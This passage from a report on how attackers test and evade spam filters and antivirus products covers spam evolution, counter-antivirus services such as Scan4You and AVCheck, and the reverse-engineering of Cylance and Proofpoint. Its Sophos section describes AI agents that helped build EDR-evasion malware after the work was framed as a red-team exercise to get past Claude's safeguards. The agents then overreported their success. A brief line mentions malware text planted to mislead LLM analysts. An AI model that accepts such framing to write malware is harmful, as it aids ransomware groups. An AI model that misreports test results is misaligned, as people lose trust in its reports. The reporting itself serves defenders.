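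Spammers were also combining more tricks. *Trends in Spam Products and Methods* (Hulten, Penta and colleagues, 2004) compared two samples of Hotmail spam collected about a year apart. According to the conference notes from Apache, the average number of tricks per message rose from 1.33 in 2003 to 1.73 in 2004. One trick, absent from the first sample but present in 10% of the second, was to add links to respectable sites, probably to confuse services that recognise spam by its links.

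### Which tricks died out

In *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* (2010), Guerra, Guedes and colleagues studied a longer period, twelve years. They ran 2.2 million spam messages collected since 1998 through six versions of SpamAssassin released between 2002 and 2009. They used only the rules that examine the message itself, because the other checks depended on outside blacklists that they could not reconstruct for past years. For each rule, they compared how much spam matched it before and after the release of the version that introduced it. The table shows some of the largest changes in both directions.

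| What the rule detects | Year introduced | Share of spam before | Share of spam after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid Outlook message identifier | 2003 | 23% | 1% |
| Invalid date | 2002 | 23% | 4% |
| Sender's address ending in digits | 2002 | 19% | 6% |
| Subject line all in capitals | 2002 | 13% | 1% |
| Illegal characters in the subject line | 2003 | 1% | 5% |
| Drug names in the sender's name | 2009 | 1% | 8% |
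| Sending computer that gives four numbers as its name | 2007 | 2% | 9% |
| Sending computer named like a home connection | 2004 | 1% | 7% |

The tricks that died out were mostly careless details, which a spammer could correct once in a template. Of the ten rules that Guerra and colleagues listed as having gained most after their introduction, five concern the name the sending computer gives for itself. A likely reason is the growth of botnets, since the name a hijacked home computer gives tends to look like a home computer's. A trick can also survive detection because it only adds points to a message's score, and SpamAssassin doesn't mark the message as spam if the total stays below its usual threshold of 5.

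Guerra and colleagues inferred that spammers noticed when a tactic had been detected, but the filter may not explain every decline. Developers write rules for the spam that is common at the time, so many rules would match less spam later even if no spammer reacted. The timing is somewhat better evidence that spammers did react. The 2007 version recognised more than 65% of the spam from 2006, the best result of the six versions, but fewer than 30% of the messages from the year of its release. Together with Hotmail's experience of spammers adapting within a week, this makes reaction to filters a plausible cause of at least some of the change.

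Not every spammer kept up with the filter, and in 2010 about a fifth of spam still belonged to a group that even old versions usually caught. Guerra and colleagues suggested that some senders relied on outdated bulk-mail software or still believed in old methods. They contrasted this mix of spammers with formal models in which a filter faces one evolving opponent. In the best-known model, from 2004, Dalvi and colleagues described spam filtering as a game in which the spammer incurs a penalty for disguising messages and the filter anticipates the spammer's best disguise. They acknowledged that real filters face several opponents.

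A defender who drops old filter rules to focus on the most advanced spammers may let older tricks back in. Guerra and colleagues saw a possible example in 2010, when the share of spam that the 2007 version caught best began to rise again after the newer version had removed many old rules. They proposed combining old and new filters.

### From the message to the sender

Providers could not keep up with spammers by examining wording alone, because wording is very easy to change. They added other kinds of evidence, beginning with their users' judgements. Microsoft had trained its first filter on mail that 20 people labelled by hand, then left it unchanged for many months. By 2004 it was collecting labels from about 100,000 Hotmail volunteers, according to Hulten, Goodman and Rounthwaite in *Filtering Spam E-mail on a Global Scale*. Three years later, it could train a new filter on over a million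 messages in about an hour. Goodman and colleagues found that filters trained on recent spam did much better than those trained on mail even a few weeks old.

Spammers cannot easily test against user reports, because the reports come after delivery. A spammer can send a message to their own account to learn whether today's filter accepts it, but not whether thousands of recipients will report it or how the filter will treat it once it has learned from those reports. The advice in Cutwail's manual to finish quickly was therefore reasonable.

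Providers also compared incoming mail with known spam, including messages that arrived at trap addresses, which should receive no legitimate mail. So a spammer had to find a message that the classifier accepted, then vary it enough that the copies did not resemble one another.

Another source of evidence is the sender's reputation, the record of how mail from a particular network address or web domain has behaved. Its simplest form is a blacklist. When providers began blocking addresses known for spam, some spammers sent tens of millions of messages from one address in the hour or so before the lists updated, and then moved to another. Botnets gave them a much larger supply of addresses. Cutwail's records show how fast they used it up:

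| Time after a bot came online | Share of bots on at least one blacklist |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 12.8% |
| 2 hours | 29.6% |
| 3 hours | 46.4% |
| 6 hours | 75.3% |
| about 18 hours | 90% |

Cutwail's bots regularly looked themselves up on the blacklists and reported the results to the control server. The lookups were free and gave clear answers, but they were much less useful than a verdict on a message's wording. A spammer can keep rewording a message until it passes, but has to replace a blacklisted computer. A defence can therefore disclose its decisions and still hinder attackers, which fits the advice from Facebook's engineers to favour features that attackers find hard to change.

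But the cost was modest. On Spamdot.biz, a thousand infections cost about $13 in Asia and $125 in the United States, and computers that were not on a blacklist cost more. Stone-Gross and colleagues estimated that Cutwail's operators might have paid $1,500 to $15,000 on a recurring basis to maintain the botnet, compared with profits of $1.7 million to $4.2 million since June 2009.

The web domains in spam links lost their usefulness in a similar way. Storm's pharmacy campaign used 557, and a domain appeared on a blacklist on average 18 minutes after the researchers first saw it in use. Half were on the list before that. The operators generally abandoned a domain soon after it was listed.

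Filters can rely on a sender's reputation only if other senders can't forge that sender's address. Many users keep a safe list of trusted senders, and a spammer could get past the filter by forging an address on it. Two authentication systems, Sender ID and DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), let the receiving server use records in the domain name system to check that a message comes from the domain it names. When Sender ID came out in 2004, spammers adopted it faster than legitimate senders did, by registering new domains and publishing valid records for them. Goodman and colleagues did not regard this as a failure, because authentication proves only who sent a message. Its purpose was to stop forgery and to let filters learn which senders deserved trust, and a newly registered domain had not earned any. By 2007, almost 40% of legitimate mail complied with Sender ID.

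Sender reputation limits what a spammer can learn from test messages. A filter's verdict on a text holds for every copy until the filter changes, but a judgement about a sender applies only to that sender at that moment, and sending more mail can change it. How a provider treats a clean computer that has sent four test messages therefore reveals little about how it will treat that computer after an hour at Storm's average rate of 152 messages a minute. The spammer can find out only by sending the spam, which uses up the reputation the test was meant to measure.

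Tests can also expose the spammer. Kreibich and colleagues suggested that a large provider could identify a spammer's own accounts by looking for a message that goes to a few accounts, lands in the spam folder, and soon afterwards reappears in a similar form as a mass mailing.

Reputation also has weaknesses. Blacklists can block innocent people who inherit a bad network address or share one with a spammer. An attacker can also take over an account that already has a good reputation. Cutwail could supply its bots with stolen mail account logins, an option meant for what its operators considered high-quality campaigns.

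### Phishing messages written by AI

Cutwail's manual recommended friendly personal notes at a time when nobody could write a separate one for each of a million recipients. An experiment by Heiding and colleagues, described in *An LLM Agent-based Framework for Whaling Countermeasures* (2026), shows that an LLM system can now collect information about its targets, write phishing emails tailored to them and send them. The 101 participants clicked on 54% of these emails, the same rate as for emails by human experts. The rate was 12% for generic scam emails from existing collections and 56% for AI-written emails with small corrections by experts. These rates cover only emails that reached the participants, so they don't measure the success of a campaign that first has to get past a provider's filter.

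The phishing that people report is much less personal. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compares emails that LLMs wrote using people's public social media posts with emails reported to the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, from September 2023 onwards. Using LLMs as judges, the researchers classed about two thirds of a sample of 6,000 reported emails as spear phishing, meaning phishing aimed at particular targets. Only 8.6% of those met the standard for personalisation, compared with 75% to 92% of the LLM-written emails. The researchers attributed the difference mainly to the social media information, not to fluent writing. Some of the reported emails may also have been written with AI, and reports tend to miss messages that fooled everyone. Still, the comparison suggests that most attackers in the sample were not yet doing what the experiments had shown was possible.

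If spammers start using LLMs, filters that look for suspicious wording or near-identical copies will weaken most, because an LLM can write every message afresh. Blacklists and authentication don't depend on the text, so a fluent message from a blacklisted computer is as easy to refuse as a clumsy one. But these defences need a large volume of mail to learn from, and an attacker who sends twenty convincing emails from a stolen account gives them very little.

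## Criminal testing of antivirus products

People who write malware, software that steals data or damages computers, can buy the antivirus product that protects their victims, install it on their own machine and test each version of their file on it. They never see how the product works, but they learn whether it detects each version. A spammer, by contrast, has to send a message to a Gmail account to find out what Gmail's filter will do with it. Cutwail's customers tested their messages on SpamAssassin, which was only a stand-in for the providers' filters.

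There are dozens of antivirus products, though, and a malware author who wants to infect many kinds of victim would have to buy, install and update most of them. Scanning websites do that work for them.

### Public scanning sites

Administrators and security researchers upload suspicious files to VirusTotal, a public scanning site, and get back verdicts from many vendors' scanners. A malware author can use the same site to learn from a single upload which products detect a file, then change the file and upload it again to see which products' verdicts changed.

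Defenders also learn from the upload. The German technology site heise points out in *Operation Endgame* that VirusTotal stores every file. The U.S. Department of Justice noted in *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service “Scan4you” Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison* that legitimate scanning services also share data about uploads with antivirus companies and tell their users so. An attacker who tests ten versions of a program may therefore give these companies ten examples of an attack that hasn't started yet. Lowd and Meek's spam filters recovered almost completely after retraining on examples of the attack, and attackers who use a public scanning site supply such examples themselves.

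A malware author who avoids these sites keeps the malware secret but has to release it without knowing which products will detect it. To avoid this trade-off, criminals set up private sites, called counter antivirus services, which ran the same commercial products and promised not to share anything.

### Scan4You

Ruslans Bondars and Jurijs Martisevs, who were later arrested in Latvia, ran Scan4You, the best documented of these services, from 2009 to 2017. Customers could test a file against more than 35 commercial antivirus engines, according to the security company Trend Micro's account in The Tech Revolutionist's *A Five-Year Journey* (2018). Trend Micro's *The Rise and Fall of Scan4You* lists prices of $0.15 for a single scan and $30 a month for 100,000 scans. Lowd and Meek's most thorough attack on spam filters took fewer than 70,000 queries, which would fit within that monthly plan,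 so price would hardly have limited anyone's testing.

Scan4You also had an interface that let other programs submit files automatically, so customers didn't have to visit the website. The developer of Citadel, a widely used malware toolkit, built this interface into the toolkit. Smaller scanning services also used it, or resold Scan4You's scans under their own names.

Scan4You was not very profitable. Trend Micro estimated that it could have earned up to $15,000 a month in 2013 and perhaps two or three times that later, far less than online banking fraud could bring in. Trend Micro also suggested that some criminal groups built such services for their own use and later opened them to paying customers. Bondars and Martisevs used Scan4You to develop their own malware.

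The U.S. Department of Justice said that Scan4You had at least thousands of users at its height. One of them tested malware that thieves then used to steal about 40 million card numbers and 70 million addresses, phone numbers and other personal details from shops across the United States. The theft cost one retailer about $292 million. The Citadel malware infected over 11 million computers and caused more than $500 million in fraud losses. The court put the total loss from Scan4You at $20.5 billion. These figures describe the attacks that customers carried out and don't isolate the effect of testing, since some of the malware might have got through without it.

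At his trial, Bondars maintained that he had built a legitimate service and knew nothing of any particular customer's plans. The jury convicted him in May 2018 of two conspiracy charges and of aiding and abetting computer intrusions, but acquitted him of aiding and abetting wire fraud. The court sentenced him to 168 months in prison.

The appeals court upheld the convictions. In *United States v. Ruslans Bondars*, Diaz (2020) described anonymity as the key feature of Scan4You, but also based the finding of criminal intent on the two men's conduct. They had promoted Scan4You on hacking forums, advertised other malware products on its website, hidden their identities and discussed the risk of prosecution. Diaz compared Bondars to the defendant in a 1985 case, who had supplied blank plastic cards knowing that others would turn them into counterfeit credit cards.

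### What stays on the vendor's servers

Scan4You's promise of secrecy was only partly true, because only part of an antivirus product runs on the customer's computer. That part includes stored patterns of known malware, rules about suspicious behaviour and sometimes a classifier. An attacker with a copy can test it as often as they like or reverse-engineer it, as researchers did with a detector made by the company Cylance.

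Other parts of an antivirus product run on the vendor's servers. The installed product can send the vendor a file, a short fingerprint calculated from the file, or a web address, and receive a verdict. Trend Micro's *Web Reputation* describes a database that scores sites on evidence such as their age, past changes of location and signs of suspicious activity. Someone who tests an address against the database learns whether Trend Micro blocks the address but doesn't see the records behind the decision, and Trend Micro sees the query.

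The operators of Scan4You, a counter antivirus service, turned off the reports that would have revealed its file scans to Trend Micro. But customers also wanted to check whether antivirus products already blocked the web addresses they planned to use, and Scan4You could do this only by querying Trend Micro's servers. Trend Micro could see those queries for years, according to its report *Operators of Counter Antivirus Service Scan4You Convicted*.

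Trend Micro discovered a scanning service in 2012 while studying g01pack, a privately sold kit for attacking computers through software flaws. Minutes before attackers began using web addresses that hosted the kit, someone in Latvia had checked whether Trend Micro blocked those addresses. Checks on many other suspicious sites were coming from the same Latvian network addresses, and the researchers realised that a scanning service was running them.

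Malware authors usually checked their web addresses just before starting a campaign, so Trend Micro could often block a malicious domain before its first use. A check showing that a domain was not on the list might itself have led Trend Micro to add it. Two large rivals, VirusCheckMate and AVDetect, also leaked requests to Trend Micro, which used them to estimate each service's market share.

The leak also helped investigators. Trend Micro began passing information to the FBI in 2014. Bondars's lawyers claimed that the company had improperly entered Scan4You's administration page. They wanted to use this to show that people could have a legitimate need for anonymous scanning. The FBI agent conceded under cross-examination that he "may have" relied on Trend Micro's information. According to Diaz, the trial court found no allegation that it was illegal for the government to rely on it.

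People at the vendor may also review an alert later, and a tester has almost no way of seeing this. The security company Sophos sells a service in which its analysts monitor customers' computers. In *Fake AI, real malware*, its researchers reviewed 86 of the service's cases tagged for AI involvement, from the year to June 2026. They confirmed 34 as attacks involving AI. In another 25, harmless AI programming tools had triggered detections of suspicious behaviour, and the other 27 only happened to contain an AI keyword.

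Because analysts sort out such false positives, a vendor can set a lower threshold for raising an alert than for blocking a program. A program can therefore run undisturbed on a test machine while an analyst examines the alert it caused. Some vendors use LLMs to help with this analysis, and some malware authors have started putting text in their files to mislead the LLMs.

The table summarises what each side can learn from a test.

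| Part of the defence | What the tester sees | What the vendor sees |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns, rules and classifiers on the computer | A verdict each time, as often as the tester likes | Nothing, if the tester has stopped the product from reporting |
| Verdicts on files from the vendor's servers | The verdict | The file or its fingerprint, and the time |
| Reputation of web addresses | Blocked or not blocked | The address, the time and where the request came from |
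| Later review by analysts | Usually nothing until someone acts | The alert and whatever the product recorded |

A tester who stops the antivirus product from contacting its vendor can work unseen, but learns only how the local part of the defence responds. The result may not predict well what will happen on a victim's computer, where the rest of the defence is also switched on.

### AVCheck

When Scan4You went offline in May 2017, Trend Micro expected the service's customers to move to VirusCheckMate, the only large rival still running. The number of web reputation checks from VirusCheckMate hardly grew, so Trend Micro concluded that most customers had given up on such services. But this measure would miss anyone who scanned only files or set up a private test system.

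The market survived, and by 2025 criminals around the world were using AVCheck, which the Netherlands Police's *Key service for malware developers taken offline* calls one of the largest counter antivirus services. On 27 May that year, American, Dutch and Finnish authorities shut it down, seizing four web domains and the server behind them.

The seized sites also included two crypting services, Cryptor.biz and Crypt.guru. Crypting disguises malware so that antivirus programs have trouble recognising it. The U.S. Department of Justice, in *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized*, described how criminals used a crypting service to alter malware and a testing service to check whether the alteration had worked. This is the same cycle of changing and testing that Lowd and Meek simulated with spam, but sold to people who might not have been able to do either step themselves.

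Undercover investigators had bought access to the services and analysed them. According to the affidavit supporting the seizure, email addresses and other data connected the sites to known ransomware groups, which lock victims' files or steal their data and demand payment.

AVCheck's customers had paid for discretion, but the service kept records of them. TechNadu's *Operation Endgame* reports that police exploited the administrators' mistakes and obtained a database of usernames, email addresses and payment details. They also put up a fake login page to confront and warn users. "The admins did not provide the security they promised," the Dutch police said. Using AVCheck let malware authors avoid giving vendors a sample, as they would by uploading a file to a public site, but they had to trust a criminal business with information about themselves.

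In January 2026, Dutch military police arrested a 33-year-old man at Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport on suspicion of running AVCheck. Data from the seized servers had led investigators to him and to two Amsterdam companies that allegedly helped him, according to Hackread's *Dutch Police Arrest 33-Year-Old Suspect Linked to AVCheck Malware Network*. No court had yet ruled on the accusations.

### The test lab that Sophos found

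A scanning service mainly shows whether a product recognises a file. Many companies now also use endpoint detection and response (EDR), security software that monitors activity on a computer and can block malicious behaviour. To test against EDR, an attacker has to run the malware on a machine with the product installed. *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection*, published by Sophos in June 2026, describes an attacker who had built a laboratory for this and used AI agents to help run it.

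Sophos found the lab after an unfamiliar computer registered under a customer's account and the Sophos software on it raised alerts about malicious files in a test folder. Sophos does not explain how the computer got into that account. Its analysts traced the files to a repository, which stores a project's files and the history of changes to them. Many of the scripts were in Russian, and AI had written parts of them.

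The repository held two connected projects, the test lab and a control panel for exploring a victim's Windows network after a break-in. The control panel chose each step from a fixed set of actions, based on the results so far. Sophos considered this the most automated part of the operation, but it did not involve an LLM reasoning about what to do.

The lab had four virtual machines, each a simulated computer running on the attacker's own hardware:

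| Machine | Operating system | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Windows Server 2022 | Tests against Sophos |
| 2 | Windows Server 2022 | Tests against CrowdStrike |
| 3 | Windows Server 2022 | Control machine, with no EDR product |
| 4 | Ubuntu | Server for controlling compromised machines |

The attacker can use the control machine to interpret a failure. If a program fails on the Sophos machine but works on the control, the EDR product probably stopped it. If it fails on both, the program is probably broken. The attacker was also targeting Microsoft's Defender, though Sophos lists no separate machine for it.

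The attacker worked in Cursor, a programming environment with built-in AI, and gave several AI agents different jobs. One, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, handled core operations and set rules for the others. Another tested tools against the EDR products. The rest wrote documentation, set up virtual machines, load-tested network connections and looked for ways to make the operation harder to trace. The agents recorded problems and changes in the repository.

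The agents had a written plan for turning published research into tests. They were to read an article, pick out its techniques and match them to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Then they were to work out which tools they needed, prepare the lab, run the test and report the results. The plan used articles from SpecterOps, a company that tests its clients' defences by simulating attacks. Other files suggest that the attacker also took ideas from the blogs of Kaspersky, Palo Alto Networks and Bishop Fox. The attacker had also collected material from X and Telegram, but Sophos could not tell whether any of it influenced the tools.

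Before running any test, the attacker had plenty of public information about what might work, much of it from security firms. In the lab, the attacker could then get feedback from the actual products instead of guessing. Security firms publish such research partly so that others can fix the weaknesses, but agents that can read an article and try the techniques in it leave less time for those fixes.

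The human attacker set up the lab and defined the agents' roles and limits. Getting past EDR products also involved human review and repeated revision. Sophos concluded that AI mostly coordinated the malware's development and supported experiments. The malware itself contained no AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actor Uses AI to Build EDR Evasion Tools*.

The files described the project as a red team exercise, in which specialists attack an organisation with its permission to test its defences. Sophos thought the attacker probably described it this way to get around Claude's safeguards against writing malware. Its researchers linked the work to known ransomware and data theft operations. Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion* reports that Rafe Pilling, Sophos' director of threat intelligence, said the group behind those operations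 was still active and that Sophos had contacted Anthropic.

Using a central tool that generated test programs, the attacker and the agents developed nearly 80 modules, which tested more than 70 evasion techniques. The agents first reported that most attempts failed. After several rounds of changes, they reported that almost all the modules got past the EDR products.

Sophos said the lab's own test output does not necessarily support that claim, and could not determine why. Pilling thought hallucination, the tendency of LLMs to state false things as fact, likely played a part. The agents may also have assumed that a program that wasn't blocked wasn't detected. An EDR product can let a program run and still send an alert to its vendor, and an agent checking only whether the program ran would count that as a success. This second explanation is a guess, but alerts did lead to the lab's discovery.

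The records don't establish how many of the modules worked. Sophos gives no success rate of its own, and it has a commercial interest in the answer because its product was one of those attacked. The records do show that an attacker who relies on agents' reports can misjudge the defence even after testing against the real product. The error seems to have arisen when the agents interpreted or reported the results, whereas in Šrndić and Laskov's experiment on PDFrate, the attacker got misleading scores from an inaccurate stand-in.

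Labs like this appear to be uncommon so far, at least among the attacks that vendors detect. Sophos counted 38 cases involving AI in its review of the year to June 2026. Of these, 35 exploited AI products or brands, mostly by offering fake versions of popular AI software. Attackers used AI as a tool in only three, and the evidence for one of those was circumstantial. Sophos expects attackers to make more use of AI models' capabilities, and warns that cases even a few months old may already be out of date.

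Kovacs (2026), in *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate*, reports a similar finding from Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research group. Only 12 of the 405 malware samples that Unit 42 linked to AI (3%) had reached computers in real use. This figure doesn't measure how well the malware evades detection, because some developers may never have tried to spread their samples, and a vendor can count only the malware it has found.

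## Cylance and Proofpoint: two commercial detectors reconstructed by researchers

Customers of Scan4You and AVCheck mainly wanted a verdict on each file, but in 2019 two pairs of security researchers each set out to learn how a commercial detector reached its verdicts. One pair reverse-engineered Cylance's antivirus product. The other built a copy of Proofpoint's spam filter, using scores it had attached to emails.

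### What Skylight Cyber found inside Cylance

CylancePROTECT relied mainly on a neural network, whereas older antivirus products relied on stored patterns of known malware. Ryan Permeh, Cylance's founder and chief scientist, said in Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019) that the product also used patterns and fixed rules, but that the AI took precedence.

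Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini, of the Sydney company Skylight Cyber, wanted to test a product that relied as heavily as possible on AI. SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* reports that they had also tried to get CrowdStrike's product, but Cylance's was easier to obtain. The analysis, the attack and the write-up took them about a week.

The researchers studied the Cylance product's logs and code, along with patent filings and public talks, according to SC Media's *Researchers bypass Cylance's AI-based AV solution*. The log recorded a score for every file, from −1,000 (most malicious) to +1,000 (most harmless). The researchers also found a way to run the scoring part of the product on its own, so they could test any number of files in private and get an exact score each time.

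Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how the scoring worked. The product turned each file into about 7,000 numerical features, and the network reduced these to a single score. A list of exceptions could then override the score for a few dozen families of programs that the researchers believed the network had misclassified.

Ashkenazy and Zini first considered making malware resemble a program on the list of exceptions. They gave up on this because a match depended on thousands of features, some of them very hard to change. They then looked for a bias in the network. Many of its features depended on strings, the readable text inside a program, which an attacker can easily add to a file. The product stored these strings only in scrambled form, but the list of exceptions named an online game. The researchers guessed that Cylance had retrained the network to classify the game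 as harmless, and that the network might now be biased towards any file containing the game's strings.

The researchers bought the game and added text from it to a copy of Mimikatz, a well-known hacking tool. The modified copy's score rose from −852 to +999.

This is much like adding good words to spam, except that Lowd and Meek needed thousands of queries to find the best words. Against Cylance, the researchers used the list of exceptions to find the right text, without querying the company's servers.

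Ashkenazy told Vice that the bias existed because the product had been raising false positives on games. *MAB-Malware* (2020), a paper on attacking malware classifiers, also cites Cylance as a case where an effort to reduce false positives created a weakness. Skylight could only infer this explanation from the finished product. Permeh did not confirm it but conceded that, in learning what good files look like, "it's entirely possible that we overestimated the goodness" of some attributes.

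### How often the bypass worked

Accounts of the attack give several success rates.

| Test | Number of files | Share passed as harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Skylight, the ten most common malware programs of May 2019 | 10 | 100% |
| Skylight, larger sample, as reported by Vice | 384 | about 84% |
| Skylight, same sample with more of the game's text | 384 | 88.54% |
| Figure given by CERT | not stated | about 85% |
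| Cylance's internal test, as reported by CERT | not stated | 50% |

The 85% comes from the CERT Coordination Center's software vulnerability advisory, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), and probably refers to Skylight's first test of the larger sample. The 88.54% is 340 of the 384 files, which Skylight describes as "close to 90%" in its summary. Cylance's figure of 50% is much lower. CERT gives no details of Cylance's test, which may have used different malware or different text.

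The difference matters less than it seems, because an attacker who has the product can test each altered file before using it and discard those that fail. Even at 50%, the attacker would need to prepare only about two files for every one that works. CERT concluded that the attack would take little effort at either rate, and that even an unsophisticated attacker could carry it out.

In its statement of 21 July, BlackBerry Cylance (2019) also disputed Skylight's term "universal bypass", saying that the technique got past only one of the product's anti-malware components, and only in certain circumstances. Skylight had looked for other layers of protection by running altered malware on machines with the product installed, and nothing stopped it. But the bypass was not literally universal, because it failed on 44 of the 384 files.

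### The fix and the dispute over publication

Skylight published its findings on 18 July 2019 without telling Cylance first. Three days later, Cylance announced a fix that added checks for tampering with a file's features, changed the model to detect when some features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. Cylance had already corrected the scoring on its own servers but still had to send new software to customers' computers.

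Ashkenazy had predicted that a quick fix would amount to a blacklist, which attackers would easily defeat, but Cylance's changes went further. CERT expected them to block the text that Skylight had used and to make similar tricks harder to find. However, it thought attackers could almost certainly still manipulate the remaining features enough to evade the detector. It based this on attacks against image-recognition neural networks, and acknowledged that it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files limits attackers more than that of images.

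The lack of notice drew criticism. In *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, Loeb (2019) called Skylight "completely irresponsible" and said it had gained attention at the expense of its credibility. Ashkenazy told SearchSecurity that he and Zini "did not consider this to be a software vulnerability". Cylance did call it a vulnerability, and it led to a CERT advisory. Ashkenazy also said that, after publication, Skylight had given Cylance all the technical information it needed.

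Skylight at first withheld the name of the game and the list of strings, then released both about seven weeks later at a conference in Sydney. By then Cylance had told CERT that it had fully fixed the problem. Skylight said the attack still worked on the home edition, but it had not been able to check the business edition. If Skylight was right about the home edition, the second publication exposed home users more than the first, because attackers no longer had to find the strings themselves.

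### The scores in Proofpoint's mail headers

Will Pearce and Nick Landers could imitate Proofpoint's email filter without taking the product apart, because the filter wrote details of its spam scoring into the headers of the messages it examined. In *Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (2019), they describe collecting scored messages and using them to train a "copy-cat" model that stood in for the filter. According to the National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), an attacker could use what the copy revealed to write emails that got better scores.

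Headers normally go to the recipient, so an outsider should not see them. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) explains that some customers' mail servers returned undeliverable messages to the sender with the scores still in the headers. Graham-Cumming had warned in 2004 about what spammers could learn from delivery-failure notices, and these notices also revealed a numerical score.

AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, describes a filter that scored each word and marked an email as spam if the total was too low. That would make it like early filters that added up word weights, which are particularly easy to reconstruct from their scores.

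Proofpoint disputed the importance of the leak. It said the score the researchers had copied was an intermediate result that the filter did not use directly to block spam, and that the filter played no part in detecting malware. The company updated its spam rules every five minutes, and most customers also used a newer engine that adjusted its scoring in real time for each recipient. Proofpoint said nobody could reconstruct this engine from a batch of collected scores.

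The point about the intermediate score is weaker than the others, because a copy of that score can still show which changes are likely to help, as long as the score influences the result. Scoring that differs between recipients protects better, for the same reason that Graham's personal filters do. An attacker could still use a copy of the older filter against customers who had only that filter.

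Proofpoint rated the severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10, because it treated the problem as a small loss of confidential information. The rating is therefore a poor guide to how much unwanted mail an attacker could deliver by exploiting the leak. Neither the vulnerability record nor Proofpoint's reply gives a delivery rate for emails written using the copy, so the practical benefit to attackers is much less certain than in the Cylance case.

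Proofpoint told customers to close the leak by configuring its product to reject mail for nonexistent recipients before it reached their own servers. They could also remove the scores from the headers without affecting the filtering. Customers mostly used the scores to see how the filter had judged a message.

Cylance had no equally simple remedy. Even if it had removed the scores from its logs, every customer's computer would still have held the network, the features and the list of exceptions, so an attacker with the product could have produced new scores. Proofpoint could protect its filter by changing the outputs that leaked information, but Cylance had to change the detector.

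In 2022–23, Proofpoint sponsored a student project to improve its own tools for testing how malicious emails could evade its models and still be readable. Harvey Mudd College's *Developing Tools for Testing Adversarial Attacks Against Natural Language Classifiers* (2023) describes the project.

### Copying antivirus products from their verdicts

Rigaki and Garcia later studied how much an attacker can learn from an antivirus product that returns only "malicious" or "harmless". In *Stealing and Evading Malware Classifiers and Antivirus at Low False Positive Conditions* (2022), they trained stand-ins on such verdicts, using active learning to pick the files whose verdicts were likely to improve the stand-in most. Their best stand-ins agreed with the antivirus products on up to 99% of files after fewer than 4,000 queries. They reached similar agreement with published malware classifiers, using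 less than 4% of the amount of data used to train the originals.

They then used the stand-ins to develop malware that would evade the real products. This worked less often than developing the malware against the products directly, but direct testing was slow and, when the products were connected to the internet, easy to detect. Trend Micro's observation of Scan4You shows why an attacker might accept a lower success rate to keep their testing from being detected.

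*Offensive Applications of Machine Learning in Cybersecurity* (Rigaki, 2025) restates these results, with a budget of 4,000 queries for antivirus products and 25,000 for the published classifiers. It also describes a newer algorithm, MEME, that copies a detector and develops evasive malware in one process.

In a larger study from September 2026, *Breaking the Black Box*, Yang, Wang and colleagues built stand-ins for 11 antivirus products, including Windows Defender, Kaspersky and the open-source ClamAV. The stand-ins agreed with the products on an average of 97.43% of test files. The better of Rigaki and Garcia's two methods, trained on the same files, averaged 94.67%. These averages are a better estimate of how closely a stand-in can match a commercial product than the earlier "up to 99%", which describes only the best results.

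A high agreement rate can overstate how well a stand-in imitates a product, because both will often be right. The 11 products classified 91.46% of the test files correctly on average, so a perfect malware detector would have agreed with them that often without imitating them at all. The stand-ins did better because they also learned the products' mistakes. FProtect, for example, was right on only 66% of the files, but its stand-in matched it on 98%.

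The main advance was finding which parts of a file led to the verdict. Yang and colleagues repeatedly altered malicious files and recorded which changes made each product stop detecting them. In about 93% of cases, fewer than 20 bytes were critical, often in files of hundreds of thousands of bytes. The researchers then trained the stand-ins to predict where these bytes would be in other files. ClamAV's detection patterns are public, so the researchers could check their results directly. In 97% of the cases where they could recover the matching pattern, it overlapped with the bytes they had found.

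They tested three ways of altering malware to get it past the products. All three used the stand-ins, but only one used the predicted locations.

| Method | Average share of files that evaded the product |
|---|---|
| GAMMA, guided by the stand-in's verdicts | 9.43% |
| MalGuise, guided by the stand-in's verdicts | 20.87% |
| Disguising the predicted critical bytes | 83.78% |

Success with the third method ranged from 75% for ClamAV to 92% for DrWeb. The low rates for the other two methods show that a stand-in can predict a product's verdicts very well and still be little help in evading it. The researchers tested only 48 of the altered programs to see whether they still worked, and 44 did, so some of the files counted as successes may have been broken.

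The 2026 study used far more queries than Rigaki and Garcia's. Finding the critical bytes took an average of 66.5 queries per malicious file, and the training set contained 100,478 such files. If that average holds for both products, each would need about 6.7 million queries. At the reported 1.91 seconds per file, the work would take a little over two days. The 2026 study therefore replaces the earlier one as a measure of how accurately a detector can be copied, but not as an estimate of how few queries an attacker needs.

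The researchers could make so many queries because they ran the products on their own computers and none of the vendors limited the number of queries during the subscription. A mail provider, by contrast, would have many chances to notice millions of test messages.

Yang and colleagues studied only how the products inspect files, not how they respond when a program runs. They note that analysing the file on the vendor's servers or monitoring the program's behaviour might still catch a file that passed. Because most of the detections depended on a few bytes, the study mainly shows how to recover fixed patterns. A neural network like Cylance's may base its decision on much more of a file, which would make the same method slower.

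The copies also remained accurate as the products changed. Over seven months of updates to the seven products that the researchers could follow, average agreement between copy and product fell only from 97.53% to 95.94%. The share of altered files that evaded detection fell by about 7 percentage points on average and by 16 for Windows Defender. One likely reason is that vendors have little cause to change a pattern that already detects an old malware file. Ordinary updates may therefore include no examples of the attack, unlike the retraining in Lowd and Meek's experiment.

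### Adding decoys to the verdicts

The same team later proposed making copying harder by adding a second set of patterns to the scanner as decoys (Yang, Wang and colleagues, *Signature Knowledge Shielding*, October 2026). A small neural network flags any file containing a block of data similar to one taken from known malware. The scanner reports a file as malicious if it matches either an original pattern or a decoy.

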